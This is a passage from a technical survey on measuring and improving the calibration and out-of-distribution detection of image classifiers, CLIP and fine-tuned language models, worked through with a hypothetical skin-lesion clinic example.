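For the group at 95%, the squared gap is 0.0121 and the correction is $0.84 \times 0.16/49 = 0.0027$. For the two smaller groups, the correction is larger than the squared gap, so their contributions are negative. The total is 0.0012, which makes the RMS error 0.035 instead of 0.085. If the developers had found the same accuracies with ten times as many photographs in each group, the corrected RMS error would be 0.082, because much less of the gap could be noise.

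Kumar and colleagues proved that this estimator needs a number of test examples that grows with the square root of the number of groups, while the ordinary estimator needs a number that grows in proportion to the number of groups. On CIFAR-10, it came closer than the ordinary estimator to the error measured on the full test set, especially with few examples or many groups. The estimate can be negative on a small test set, which is best read as no evidence of miscalibration.

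Another approach avoids sharp boundaries between groups. *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (2022) proves that ECE can jump when predictions barely change. Suppose a classifier gives 50% confidence to 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones. Its ECE is zero. If its confidence shifted to 50.1% on the right answers and 49.9% on the wrong ones, and a boundary between groups lay at 50%, its ECE would be 49.9 points. The shifted confidences are arguably better, since they separate right answers from wrong ones, and changing each by only a tenth of a point would make the classifier calibrated again.

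Błasiok and Nakkiran remove the jump by smoothing. Their measure, SmoothECE, works as follows:

1. At each confidence level, average the differences between outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong) and confidence over all the predictions, giving nearby predictions more weight.
2. Average the absolute values of these results, giving more weight to levels where predictions are common.
3. Adjust the width of the smoothing until it equals the resulting error, and report that number.

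The last step means developers don't have to choose a width. If a width of 0.08 produces an error of 0.08, SmoothECE is 0.08. The *distance to calibration* is the smallest average change in the predictions that would make them perfectly calibrated. Błasiok and Nakkiran prove that SmoothECE is at least half this distance and at most twice its square root. These bounds are loose, so a SmoothECE of 0.08 is compatible with any distance from 0.0016 to 0.16.

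Grouping predictions by their stated probability is reasonable when a system gives only a few distinct probabilities, like Finnish rain forecasts in multiples of 10%. Smoothing is more useful for a neural network, whose confidence can take almost any value.

Arrieta-Ibarra, Gujral and colleagues (2022), in *Metrics of Calibration for Probabilistic Predictions*, point out that smoothing, like grouping, requires choosing a width, so they plot cumulative differences instead. The developers would sort the photographs by confidence and keep a running total of right answers minus expected right answers. In the example, the total goes from 0 to +1 after the 20 photographs at 55%, to −0.5 after the next 30, and to −6 at the end. A steep fall marks a range of confidence where the classifier is overconfident, and the developers don't have to choose any groups to find it.

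For large image classifiers, the choice between grouping and smoothing may matter less in practice than in theory. *How Flawed Is ECE?* (Chidambaram et al., 2024) compared ordinary ECE with a smoothed version on pre-trained image classifiers and found that the two tracked each other closely. *Calibration without labels in multiple testing* (2026), which applies calibration to statistical tests, also reports that a smoothed diagram mostly agreed with the grouped one. For a clinic with a few hundred photographs, noise is a bigger concern than jumps at the group boundaries.

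### Probabilities for the other classes

ECE and RMS error normally check only the probability of the predicted class. Suppose the skin classifier gives each of 200 photographs a 90% probability of common mole, 5% of melanoma and 5% of all other conditions combined. If 176 of them are moles and 24 are melanomas, the classifier's accuracy is 88%, 2 points below its confidence. But 12% of these patients have melanoma, more than twice the stated 5%. A clinic that ordered biopsies only when the stated probability of melanoma was above 10% would biopsy none of these patients.

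Kumar and colleagues therefore also measure *marginal* calibration. For each class, they compare the probability the classifier assigned to it with how often that class was correct, including on photographs where the classifier predicted another class. They average the squared differences over the classes and take the square root. The developers can give dangerous classes more weight in the average, which seems wise for melanoma.

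Lane lists a stricter definition, which requires the whole set of probabilities to be right at once. Among all photographs to which the model assigns 90% for mole, 5% for melanoma and 5% for the rest, the actual frequencies would have to match those percentages. This is hard to test because few photographs share the same five probabilities, and it becomes impractical with 1,000 classes. A realistic compromise for the clinic is to check each class separately, and most carefully where a mistake would be serious.

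### Gaps hidden within subgroups

Calibration errors can also cancel between groups of patients. Suppose the classifier is 80% confident about each of 100 photographs, and is right on 45 of the 50 photographs of light skin but only 35 of the 50 of dark skin. Its overall accuracy is 80%, so ECE is zero, although the classifier is 10 points underconfident on light skin and 10 points overconfident on dark skin.

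A *grouping diagram*, which Lane describes as uncommon, can reveal such gaps. It splits the predictions at each confidence level into two groups based on the inputs' features, using the split that gives the largest difference in accuracy. This can uncover a problem that nobody thought to check for, but searching for the largest difference will also turn up some differences that are due to chance. With 50 photographs in each group, the 20-point difference between light and dark skin has a standard error of nearly 8 points. That is fairly strong evidence if the developers planned the comparison, but much weaker if they found it after trying many splits. Developers should use new photographs to confirm any difference they find by searching.

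### Calibrated but uninformative

A classifier that is right 75% of the time and always gives 75% confidence has an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero, but its confidence can't be used to tell which predictions are wrong.

The classifier with the three groups is also right 75% of the time. Its ECE is worse, but its confidence gives some indication of which answers are wrong. If the clinic referred the 50 photographs with the lowest confidence, its dermatologists would see 17 of the 25 errors. Referring 50 at random would catch 12 or 13 on average.

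### The Brier score and log loss

The *Brier score* takes both properties into account. In its simplest form, it is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower scores are better. At 95% confidence, the squared difference is $0.05^2 = 0.0025$ for a right answer and $0.95^2 = 0.9025$ for a wrong one.

The multiclass Brier score compares each class's predicted probability with 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Some papers sum the squared differences over the classes and others average them, so the same five-class predictions can score five times higher in one paper than in another.

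The simple version splits exactly into two parts:

$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}(\text{conf}_b - \text{acc}_b)^2}_{\text{calibration}} + \underbrace{\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\text{acc}_b(1-\text{acc}_b)}_{\text{refinement}}$$

The calibration term is the square of the RMS error. The *refinement* term is small when every group is almost entirely right or almost entirely wrong. Hebbalaguppe and colleagues use "refinement" for a measure on which higher is better. The split is exact only if all the predictions in a group have the same confidence, as they do here.

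*Log loss*, the loss that networks usually train on, is the average of $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability assigned to the correct class. It penalizes confident errors much more heavily than the Brier score does. The photograph that the classifier called eczema at 97% got 1.8% for psoriasis and 0.24% for melanoma. If it shows psoriasis, the log loss is 4.0, and if it shows melanoma, 6.0. The five-class Brier score, averaged over the classes, is nearly the same in both cases, at 0.381 and 0.387. Log loss therefore better reveals when a classifier has nearly ruled out a disease that the patient has. But a few mislabelled photographs can easily dominate it, and it becomes infinite if the correct class gets a probability of zero.

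The table compares three classifiers that are all right 75% of the time. The third is the original classifier with its confidences changed to the measured accuracies of 84%, 70% and 60%. Log loss here treats each answer as simply right or wrong:

| Classifier | ECE | Calibration term | Refinement term | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.080 | 0.0073 | 0.1782 | 0.1855 | 0.582 |
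| Always 75% | 0 | 0 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 | 0.562 |
| Original, corrected | 0 | 0 | 0.1782 | 0.1782 | 0.538 |

The corrected classifier has the best Brier score and the best log loss. The original has a slightly better Brier score than the classifier that always gives 75%, because the original's confidence is informative. But its log loss is worse, because each of its eight errors at 95% has a loss of 3.0, compared with 1.4 for an error at 75%.

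### The correlation with accuracy

In the original classifier, refinement makes up 96% of the Brier score, so a large improvement in calibration would barely change the total. Making the classifier more accurate would usually change it far more. This explains why the Brier score followed accuracy so closely in *Safetywashing*, for which Ren and colleagues tested 44 image classifiers on ImageNet and 26 chat models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge:

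| Measure | Correlation with accuracy, image classifiers | Correlation with accuracy, chat models |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 98.5% | 95.5% |
| RMS calibration error | 15.2% | 20.1% |

A positive correlation here means that more accurate models get better scores. The pattern was even clearer in language models without chat training, where the correlation was 98.6% for the Brier score and 2.5% for RMS error. The results reportedly didn't change significantly on other datasets or after adjusting the models' temperature.

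Ren and colleagues conclude that using the Brier score to compare the calibration of different models is highly misleading. Suppose the clinic replaces a classifier that is right 84% of the time and always gives 84% confidence with one that is right 92% of the time and always gives 99%. The Brier score improves from 0.134 to 0.079, even though the old classifier was perfectly calibrated and the new one is overconfident by 7 percentage points. The score improved because accuracy rose, so a developer who presented it as progress on calibration would be wrong.

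The low correlations for RMS error are less certain than the high ones for the Brier score. With 26 models, a rough 95% interval around 20.1% runs from about −20% to 55%, and the real uncertainty is larger because models from the same family aren't independent. The true correlation could be above Ren and colleagues' 40% cutoff for "low". Still, the gap between the correlations for the two measures is far too large to be chance.

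A low correlation with accuracy also doesn't make a measure good, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge. A random number would have no correlation with accuracy. The case for RMS error as a safety measure has to rest on how people use the confidence, such as referring patients to a specialist when confidence is low.

### The case for proper scoring rules

The Brier score and log loss are *proper scoring rules*, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by giving the true probability. If an answer has a probability $q$ of being right and the classifier gives it a confidence of $c$, the expected Brier score is

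$$q(1-c)^2 + (1-q)c^2 = (c-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

This is smallest when $c = q$. ECE and RMS error don't have this property. A developer can bring both close to zero by replacing every confidence with the classifier's average accuracy, which removes all information about which answers are doubtful. In the table, that change would turn the first classifier into the second. RMS error would fall from 0.085 to zero, while the Brier score would get slightly worse.

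Ren and colleagues accept that the Brier score may isolate calibration when researchers compare ways of correcting one model, but they still recommend RMS error for that purpose. That recommendation is too strong, because RMS error alone can't distinguish a correction that preserves useful differences in confidence from one that erases them. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024) found that smoothed reliability diagrams made it hard to compare two correction methods because they left out *sharpness*, which corresponds to the refinement part of the score. It recommends plotting both calibration and sharpness.

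Refinement is distinct from accuracy. The three classifiers in the table are equally accurate, but the one that always gives 75% has worse refinement, and its confidence wouldn't help choose which patients should see a specialist. Ren and colleagues prefer a measure without the refinement term, which removes most of the influence of general ability but also the part of the score that shows whether confidence can identify errors.

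Proper scores such as the Brier score and log loss also have a statistical advantage. They are averages over individual predictions, so they don't require sorting predictions into groups, and a small test set makes them noisy but doesn't bias them upward. The Brier score loses this advantage when developers split it into its two terms, because the split requires groups.

None of these scores reflects the decision the clinic has to make. If the clinic accepts answers above 80% confidence, correcting the example's 95% to 84% changes nothing, because it would still accept the answers for those 50 photographs. If it accepts only answers above 90%, the correction means a dermatologist sees all 50. *Calibration Error for Decision Making* (2024) describes a measure based on such decisions, called *U-calibration error*. It is the most that someone could lose, across all decisions with limited stakes,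 by acting on the predictions rather than always taking whichever single action works best overall. But a classifier that always gives 75% and is right 75% of the time has a U-calibration error of zero, so this measure doesn't reward refinement either.

The clinic should therefore report accuracy, RMS error and the Brier score, along with the RMS error that noise alone would produce on a test set of that size. If a new classifier has a better Brier score but the same RMS error, the developers can claim that its predictions are better overall, but not that its confidence is better calibrated. If RMS error falls while the Brier score rises, they should check whether a correction has made the confidences too similar to be useful.

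## How pre-training and fine-tuning change both measures in image classifiers

By 2018, most computer-vision researchers started from a network pre-trained on ImageNet. *Rethinking ImageNet Pre-training* (2018) questioned whether they needed to by comparing networks that find and outline objects in COCO, a large collection of labelled photographs. Pre-training sped up learning, but networks that started from random parameters did as well in the end if they trained for about as long as pre-training and fine-tuning take together.

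The skin classifier names what is in a photograph, whereas the COCO networks also had to locate it. The paper suggests that pre-training may have helped the COCO networks less because their task differed from ImageNet's. But the result raised the question of whether pre-training improves anything besides training speed. Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that it does, and that researchers had missed the benefits by looking mainly at accuracy.

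### Pre-training against training from scratch

The networks were Wide ResNets, which have more features in each layer than standard ResNets. Some trained from scratch for 100 passes through the task's data. Others first trained for 100 passes on shrunken ImageNet images, then fine-tuned all their parameters for 10 passes on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, or 20 on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs from 200 of ImageNet's classes. For Tiny ImageNet, the pre-training data excluded those 200 classes.

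The anomaly score was MSP. The AUROC figures are averages over eight OOD sets and five runs, and all figures are percentages:

| Task | AUROC, scratch | AUROC, pre-trained | RMS calibration error, scratch | RMS calibration error, pre-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 91.5 | 94.5 | 6.4 | 2.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 69.4 | 83.1 | 13.3 | 3.6 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 71.8 | 73.9 | 8.5 | 4.2 |

RMS calibration error fell by more than half on all three tasks, and the choice of pre-training data made little difference. For example, a network pre-trained on photographs of scenes had an error of 3.1% on CIFAR-10, whose classes are animals and vehicles.

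The detection results look much less consistent once they are separated by OOD set:

| OOD set | CIFAR-100, scratch | CIFAR-100, pre-trained | Tiny ImageNet, scratch | Tiny ImageNet, pre-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 48.8 | 96.5 | 49.4 | 67.4 |
| Rademacher noise | 52.3 | 98.8 | 70.7 | 75.0 |
| Blobs | 85.9 | 89.6 | 76.2 | 69.5 |
| Textures | 73.5 | 79.7 | 68.7 | 72.4 |
| House numbers | 74.5 | 79.6 | 86.6 | 89.1 |
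| Scenes (Places365) | 74.1 | 74.6 | 76.8 | 74.6 |
| Scenes (LSUN) | 70.5 | 70.9 | 73.2 | 71.6 |
| Other objects | 75.5 | 75.3 | 72.7 | 71.7 |

The "other objects" are CIFAR-10 photographs for the CIFAR-100 networks, and photographs of classes outside ImageNet's 1,000 for the Tiny ImageNet ones.

On CIFAR-100, about 86% of the gain came from the two kinds of random noise. Without them, the average AUROC would have risen only from 75.7% to 78.3%. CIFAR-10 photographs were no easier to detect than before, although the pre-training data included many classes related to CIFAR-10's (the paper lists 153). On Tiny ImageNet, detection got worse on four of the eight sets, and without Gaussian noise the average would have fallen slightly.

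A classifier that is as confident about static as about a photograph has a real fault. But patients seldom upload static, and detection of unfamiliar diseases would probably improve by less than 14 points. The CIFAR-10 results are more encouraging because detection improved on all eight sets, including photographs from CIFAR-100, where AUROC rose from 87.1% to 90.7%.

### The unequal training recipes

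The two groups of networks differed in their training as well as their starting points. The pre-trained networks made a tenth or a fifth as many passes through the task's data and trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training to discourage memorisation.

The number of passes could affect calibration by itself. Once a network classifies every training photograph correctly, it can still reduce its training loss by increasing its logits. Doubling all the logits could raise its confidence in a right answer from 93.2% to 99.9% and cut the loss from 0.071 to 0.001 without changing any answers. On new photographs, this also raises its confidence in wrong answers. The logits have less time to grow in ten passes than in a hundred, and networks are often better calibrated early in fine-tuning than later.

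The existing comparison measures the combined effect of pre-training and a short fine-tuning run. Separating the two effects would require fine-tuning the pre-trained networks for longer and stopping some of the networks trained from scratch earlier. The comparison still helps a developer choose between two standard training procedures, but it doesn't show that a pre-trained network will stay well calibrated however long it trains.

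Accuracy is another possible explanation. The paper argues that pre-training can improve calibration and detection while barely affecting accuracy, but it gives no accuracy figures for the networks in these experiments. In a separate experiment with unequal class sizes, networks of the same design had an error rate on CIFAR-100 of 33.5% with pre-training and 47.0% without, even when the imbalance was mildest. If the networks in the detection tests differed anywhere near as much, some of the gain in AUROC may have come from better classification.

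### Does detection measure anything beyond accuracy?

More accurate classifiers should also detect anomalies better, at least with MSP. A classifier tends to be less confident about the familiar photographs it misclassifies, so these look anomalous and cause false alarms. A more accurate classifier misclassifies fewer photographs. Its features may also separate objects better, including objects it has no label for.

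In *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021) studied this with vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and learn how each patch relates to the others. They took networks pre-trained on ImageNet-21K, fine-tuned all the parameters on CIFAR-100, and tried to detect photographs from CIFAR-10. The best earlier AUROC on this task was 85%. A fine-tuned transformer with the Mahalanobis score reached 96%, about the same as the researchers scored when they attempted a similar task by eye.

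They compared several designs:

| Network | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 | AUROC, MSP | AUROC, Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiT, smaller (a ResNet) | 87.0% | 81.2% | 81.7% |
| BiT, larger | 91.6% | 83.7% | 90.1% |
| MLP-Mixer | 90.4% | 90.2% | 95.3% |
| Transformer, pre-trained without labels | 89.0% | 81.3% | 88.8% |
| Transformer, stopped early | 88.7% | 88.8% | 93.1% |
| Transformer | 91.0% | 91.9% | 95.5% |
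| Transformer with ResNet layers | 91.7% | 92.1% | 96.2% |
| Larger transformer | 94.7% | 94.3% | 98.0% |

Anomaly detection closely followed accuracy among the transformers pre-trained with labels. The model whose fine-tuning was stopped early was less accurate and worse at detecting anomalies than the one that was fully fine-tuned, and the largest model was best at both. Fort and colleagues conclude that less accurate transformers are also worse detectors.

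Across all eight networks, the correlation between accuracy and MSP's AUROC is about 72%. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al.), which leaves out anomaly detection, counts correlations below 40% as low, so by that standard this benchmark would appear to test general ability. But with only eight networks, a rough 95% interval for the correlation runs from 4% to 95%, and several of the networks are closely related.

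Networks with similar accuracy can differ widely in how well they detect anomalies. The larger BiT was slightly more accurate than the standard transformer, but its MSP AUROC was 8.2 points lower. Both were pre-trained on ImageNet-21K, so the difference can't come from one having seen more of CIFAR-10's classes. On the reverse task, detecting CIFAR-100 photographs with networks tuned on CIFAR-10, the smaller BiT and the MLP-Mixer were both about 97.5% accurate, but their MSP AUROCs were 85.9% and 96.3%, respectively.

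So detection measures something that accuracy doesn't, and the clinic's most accurate candidate may not be the best at catching impetigo. The transformer pre-trained without labels was as accurate as the one that stopped early, but its AUROC was 7.6 points lower with MSP and 4.3 points lower with Mahalanobis. The cause of this remaining difference is less clear. Labelled pre-training may produce better features in general, or it may help here because ImageNet-21K's labels already distinguish the cats and trucks that the test treats as unknown.

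Pre-trained features also make example outliers more useful. Fort and colleagues trained a simple classifier on a transformer's features, with extra classes for the outliers, and used the total probability of the familiar classes to detect anomalies. Training with one outlier image from each CIFAR-10 class raised the AUROC to 98.7%, and ten per class raised it to 99.5%. But the test outliers came from the same ten classes, so the clinic couldn't expect the same improvement for a disease it had no photographs of.

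### Larger networks under covariate shift

Naganuma, Hataya and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned 100 pre-trained networks with 3 million to 600 million parameters for *An Empirical Study of Pre-trained Model Selection for Out-of-Distribution Generalization and Calibration*. In the title, "out-of-distribution" refers to covariate shift. One of their datasets, PACS, shows the same seven kinds of object in photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. They fine-tuned on three styles and tested on the fourth, so every test image had a correct label among the seven and an anomaly detector would have had nothing to reject.

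Networks that were larger or pre-trained on more images were generally more accurate and better calibrated on the unfamiliar style. Each tenfold increase in the number of parameters reduced ECE by roughly the same amount. The VGGs and MLP-Mixers didn't follow this trend, and EfficientNets, whose designs came from an automated search for high ImageNet accuracy, were poorly calibrated after fine-tuning.

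The choice of network affected accuracy far more than the choice of training method did. On OfficeHome, which shows household objects in four styles, a ResNet-50 with ordinary training was 62.7% accurate on the unfamiliar style. The best specialised training method raised this to 64.7%, while a large transformer with ordinary training reached 87.4%.

Such a large rise in accuracy can improve calibration by itself. If both networks had an average confidence of 95% on the unfamiliar style, the gap between confidence and accuracy would be 32.3 points for the ResNet-50 and 7.6 points for the transformer, although the transformer would be no more cautious. Naganuma and colleagues infer that larger networks become less overconfident, which is correct in the sense that the gap shrinks. But a smaller gap doesn't show that these networks recognise unfamiliar styles and lower their confidence.

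That distinction hardly matters to a clinic that wants reliable percentages after buying a new camera. The researchers found similar trends on medical images from a hospital they had left out of fine-tuning, which is close to the clinic's situation. But their results don't show how well a network would detect a new disease such as impetigo. Even the networks that perform best with new cameras need a separate test on new diseases, since the largest networks in earlier comparisons still failed to flag many photographs of new classes.

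### How fine-tuning distorts features

All of the fine-tuning so far changed the whole network. Training only the last layer leaves the pre-trained features intact, and Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) found in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* that this can improve accuracy on shifted images. Averaged over ten datasets with a covariate shift, tuning the whole network gave 85% accuracy on familiar images and 59% on shifted ones, while tuning only the last layer gave 83% and 66%.

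Their explanation is that fine-tuning changes the features in some directions and leaves others alone. A small example with invented numbers shows how. Suppose each input has two measurements, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and the right output is their sum. Pre-training has produced a single ideal feature,

$$f = b_1x_1 + b_2x_2, \qquad b_1 = b_2 = 1,$$

and the network's output is $vf$, where the last layer's parameter $v$ starts at 0. In all the task's training examples, $x_2$ happens to be 0. To get them right, the network only needs $vb_1 = 1$.

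If the developers tune only the last layer, $v$ rises to 1 and the output is $x_1 + x_2$, which is right for every input. If they tune everything in very small steps, $v$ and $b_1$ rise together and stop at about 0.79 and 1.27. $b_2$ doesn't change, because $x_2$ is zero in every training example. The output is then $x_1 + 0.79x_2$, which is still right for the training examples, but an input with $x_1 = 0$ and $x_2 = 1$ gets 0.79 instead of 1.

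The last layer has adapted to features that changed for familiar inputs but not for unfamiliar ones. Kumar and colleagues prove a more general version of this result for simple linear networks and show that stopping training early doesn't fix the problem. They also confirm that fine-tuning real networks changes the features of familiar images more than those of images from a shifted distribution.

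One remedy is to tune the last layer first and then the whole network. In the example, $v$ would already be 1 when the second stage began, so there would be no error left to correct and the features wouldn't change. On the ten datasets, this method was about 1 point more accurate than ordinary fine-tuning on familiar images and 10 points more accurate on shifted ones. It takes about the same amount of computation, because training a single layer adds little.

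Ordinary fine-tuning did better than tuning only the last layer when the shift was slight or the pre-trained features were poor. For example, a network pre-trained on ImageNet may have weak features for telling eczema from psoriasis, because no ImageNet class required them. The skin classifier could therefore lose a lot of accuracy if its developers trained only the last layer.

These experiments measured accuracy, and distortion could have the opposite effect on anomaly detection. In the example, a familiar input with $x_1 = 1$ and an unfamiliar one with $x_2 = 1$ both have a feature of 1 before fine-tuning. Afterwards, the familiar input has a feature of 1.27 and the unfamiliar one still has 1, so a detector could tell them apart. A plot by Fort and colleagues suggests something similar. Their transformer separated sunflowers from turtles before fine-tuning, but the Mahalanobis score clearly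 marked automobiles as anomalous only after fine-tuning on CIFAR-100. One plot of three classes is weak evidence, but it's a good reason not to choose a tuning method for anomaly detection by its accuracy under shift.

### Fine-tuning CLIP with few images

CLIP, the network pre-trained on images and text, can be tuned in other ways that change very few parameters. One part of it turns an image into a list of numbers, and another does the same for text. To classify a skin photograph, developers would write a phrase for each condition, such as "a photo of eczema", and compute the cosine similarity between the image's list and each phrase's list, which ranges from −1 to 1 and is higher when the two lists point in similar directions. CLIP multiplies these similarities by 100 and uses the results as logits.

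*How Does Fine-Tuning Impact Out-of-Distribution Detection for Vision-Language Models?* (Ming and Li, 2023) compares three ways to use the similarities for detection. The simplest takes the largest similarity. MSP takes the largest softmax probability after multiplying the similarities by the usual 100. *Maximum concept matching* (MCM) does the same with a smaller multiplier chosen for the dataset. In all three, a low value marks an image as anomalous.

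These two invented photographs show why the multiplier matters:

| | Photograph A | Photograph B |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to eczema | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Similarity to psoriasis | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| Similarity to the other three | 0.22, 0.20, 0.20 | 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 |
| Largest probability, multiplier of 100 | 95.0% | 50.0% |
| Largest probability, multiplier of 1 | 21.0% | 22.2% |

With a multiplier of 100, the result depends almost entirely on the closest competitor, so B, which matches two known conditions equally well, looks anomalous. With a multiplier of 1, the probabilities are useless as confidences, but B still ranks as slightly more familiar than A because its best match is further above the average.

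Ming and Li tuned CLIP with 16 images per class and left its image and text encoders unchanged. One approach, *prompt learning*, replaces the words "a photo of a" with lists of numbers that are adjusted during training. CoOp learns one set of these lists for all images, while CoCoOp adjusts them for each image. Another approach, TipAdaptorF, stores the features of the labelled images, compares new images with them, and adjusts the stored features during training.

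The results below are for Caltech-101, a collection of everyday objects. The last two columns give FPR95, here the share of OOD images missed, averaged over four OOD sets:

| Method | Accuracy | Missed, largest similarity | Missed, MCM |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 92.9% | 38.0% | 15.3% |
| TipAdaptorF | 95.7% | 14.8% | 6.1% |
| CoOp | 95.3% | 8.4% | 6.4% |
| CoCoOp | 95.0% | 5.9% | 5.0% |

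Every method improved both accuracy and detection. The features moved by only a few degrees, but familiar images moved closer to the phrase for their class and unfamiliar ones moved away from all the phrases. But a poor choice of score can waste the gain. On a smaller version of CLIP tuned with CoOp, MSP missed 26.4% of the OOD images, while MCM missed 6.2%.

Training a new last layer on CLIP's image features did less well. It missed 14.0% with MSP, about the same as MCM without fine-tuning, and 21.4% with the energy score. Ming and Li blame overfitting to the small training set. The comparison changes both the score and the tuning method, so it doesn't show how much of the difference comes from each.

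The OOD sets contain scenes, textures and plants, most of which look nothing like the familiar classes. When the familiar classes were car models, CLIP missed less than 0.1% of the OOD images before any fine-tuning, which left almost no room for improvement. In a harder test with ImageNet as the familiar data, CoOp and MCM together still missed 37.7%. These results don't establish that prompt learning would help CLIP separate impetigo from eczema, the kind of distinction the clinic needs.

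### The confidence of a fine-tuned CLIP

Prompt learning can worsen calibration. CLIP is fairly well calibrated before fine-tuning. In *Open-Vocabulary Calibration for Fine-tuned CLIP*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tuned it with seven methods on eleven datasets, using only some of the classes in each. They tested it on those classes and on the remaining ones, which CLIP can recognise from their names without further training. The tuned networks tended to be underconfident on the classes they had trained on and overconfident on the new ones.

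This is roughly the opposite of what one would expect, and the researchers trace it to the text side of the network. Prompt learning pulls the phrases for new classes away from those for the tuned classes, and the network tends to be more confident about classes that are farther from the tuned ones. *Shift-Aware Calibration for Fine-Tuned CLIP* (2025) finds that the change in the logits caused by fine-tuning is associated with calibration error, and uses this change to correct confidence.

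The pattern didn't hold in one ImageNet experiment by Wang and colleagues, where fine-tuning raised the ECE on tuned classes from 3.6% to 4.8% but lowered it on new classes from 2.1% to 1.6%. The ECE on new classes got worse, rising to 3.9%, only after the researchers applied temperature scaling fitted on the tuned classes. That makes sense because temperature scaling corrects underconfidence by raising confidence everywhere, including where it was already high enough.

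If a clinic fine-tuned CLIP on five conditions and then added "impetigo" to the list of phrases, the classifier could name impetigo, but the clinic couldn't tell from tests on the original five whether its confidence in that answer was too high.

### Calibration with less training data

Pre-training also lets developers reach a given accuracy with fewer labelled images, and many will use it to save on labelling. Liu, Sakuma and colleagues (2026), in *No Free Efficiency*, examined what this does to calibration. They fine-tuned pre-trained networks on small amounts of data and trained others from scratch on larger amounts, choosing the amounts so that each pair had nearly the same accuracy. The figures are averages over three runs:

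| Dataset and network | Accuracy, both | ECE, scratch | ECE, pre-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 68% | 21.9% | 23.2% |
| CIFAR-10, Swin transformer | 74% | 6.0% | 24.1% |
| Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 35% | 31.7% | 25.1% |
| PubFig83 (faces), ResNet-18 | 35% | 35.0% | 38.4% |

The pre-trained network had the higher calibration error in three of the four comparisons, although the difference was small in two of them. Liu and colleagues suggest that a network fine-tuned on few images fits them all sooner, and the rest of its training then makes its logits larger. They attribute the exception to the overlap between Tiny ImageNet and the ImageNet photographs used in pre-training.

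These results seem to contradict those of Hendrycks and colleagues, possibly because the two experiments made different comparisons. In the 2019 experiment, both groups of networks had the same task data, and the pre-trained ones made far fewer passes through it. In the 2026 experiment, the pre-trained ones had less data, and the researchers held accuracy constant. Pre-training could easily improve calibration in the first case and worsen it in the second. The accuracies in the 2026 experiment were also far too low for deployment, so the size of the effect may differ for a useful classifier.

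To check which case theirs resembles, the skin classifier's developers could fine-tune on 2,000, 4,000 and all 8,000 of their photographs, save the network after each pass, and measure each saved network's accuracy, RMS calibration error and share of impetigo missed. If two saved networks are equally accurate but one is much more overconfident, they should suspect that the overconfident one has trained for too long on too few photographs.

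## How fine-tuning changes both measures in language models

A language model is a network trained to predict text. It splits text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to every token that could come next. Developers can fine-tune one as a classifier, which the clinic could use to sort patients' messages into five groups: appointments, prescriptions, bills, test results and new symptoms.

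Published studies disagree on whether fine-tuning improves or worsens the calibration of language models. Knowing how each study obtains a model's confidence helps in interpreting its results, because there is more than one way to do so.

### Three sources of confidence

The developers can replace the model's last layer with a *classification layer* that outputs five logits, as they did for the skin classifier. The confidence is then the softmax probability computed from these logits.

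Developers can also keep the original last layer, list the five groups as options A to E, and read off the probability that the next token is each of those letters. Some probability usually goes to other tokens, such as "The" or "Sure". If A gets 36%, the other four letters get 4% in total, and all other tokens get 60%, the confidence in A is 36%, or 90% if the developers rescale the five letters' probabilities to add up to 100%.

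Researchers can also ask the model how sure it is and use the number it writes. That number is generated text, so it need not match the probability of the answer token. A model could give answer A a probability of 60% and then write that it is 95% sure. A finding about one source of confidence may therefore not hold for the others.

### BERT and RoBERTa

Desai and Durrett (2020), in *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*, measured the classification layer's confidence in BERT and RoBERTa, two language models with 110 million parameters each that many researchers used at the time. They fine-tuned both for three tasks, then tested them on data from the same source and on harder data from another source with the same kinds of answer. The table compares RoBERTa's ECE with that of ESIM, a smaller network without this pre-training:

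| Task | ESIM, same source | RoBERTa, same source | ESIM, other source | RoBERTa, other source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 1.33% | 1.93% | 12.78% | 3.62% |
| Do two sentences mean the same? | 3.65% | 2.33% | 8.38% | 9.55% |
| Which continuation is most plausible? | 7.01% | 1.76% | 19.57% | 11.93% |

Desai and Durrett conclude that pre-trained models are much better calibrated under such shifts. This holds for two of the tasks, but not for the second task, where the other source was Twitter and both BERT and RoBERTa were slightly worse calibrated than ESIM.

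RoBERTa's result in the last row is more impressive than it looks, because its confidence fell a long way along with its accuracy. Accuracy fell from 82% to 42% on the harder data. Average confidence can't differ from accuracy by more than the ECE, so it must have dropped from at least 80% to at most 54%. The model was still overconfident, or at least badly calibrated.

*Label smoothing* trains the network toward a probability of 90% for the correct answer instead of 100%. Because this lowers the model's confidence, it cut RoBERTa's ECE on the harder continuations, where the model is often wrong, from 11.93% to 2.14%, but raised it on the original ones, where the model is usually right, from 1.76% to 8.81%.

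These results describe models after fine-tuning. They can't show whether fine-tuning made calibration better or worse, because a new classification layer has no meaningful confidence before training.

### Instruction tuning

A chat assistant starts as a *base model*, pre-trained on general text. Developers then fine-tune it to follow instructions and give responses people prefer. Both versions can answer multiple-choice questions, so researchers can compare them directly.

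Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, did this for six pairs of models on MMLU, the test of general knowledge, using the probability of the answer token:

| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, tuned | ECE, base | ECE, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 62.8% | 68.8% | 6.6% | 11.8% |
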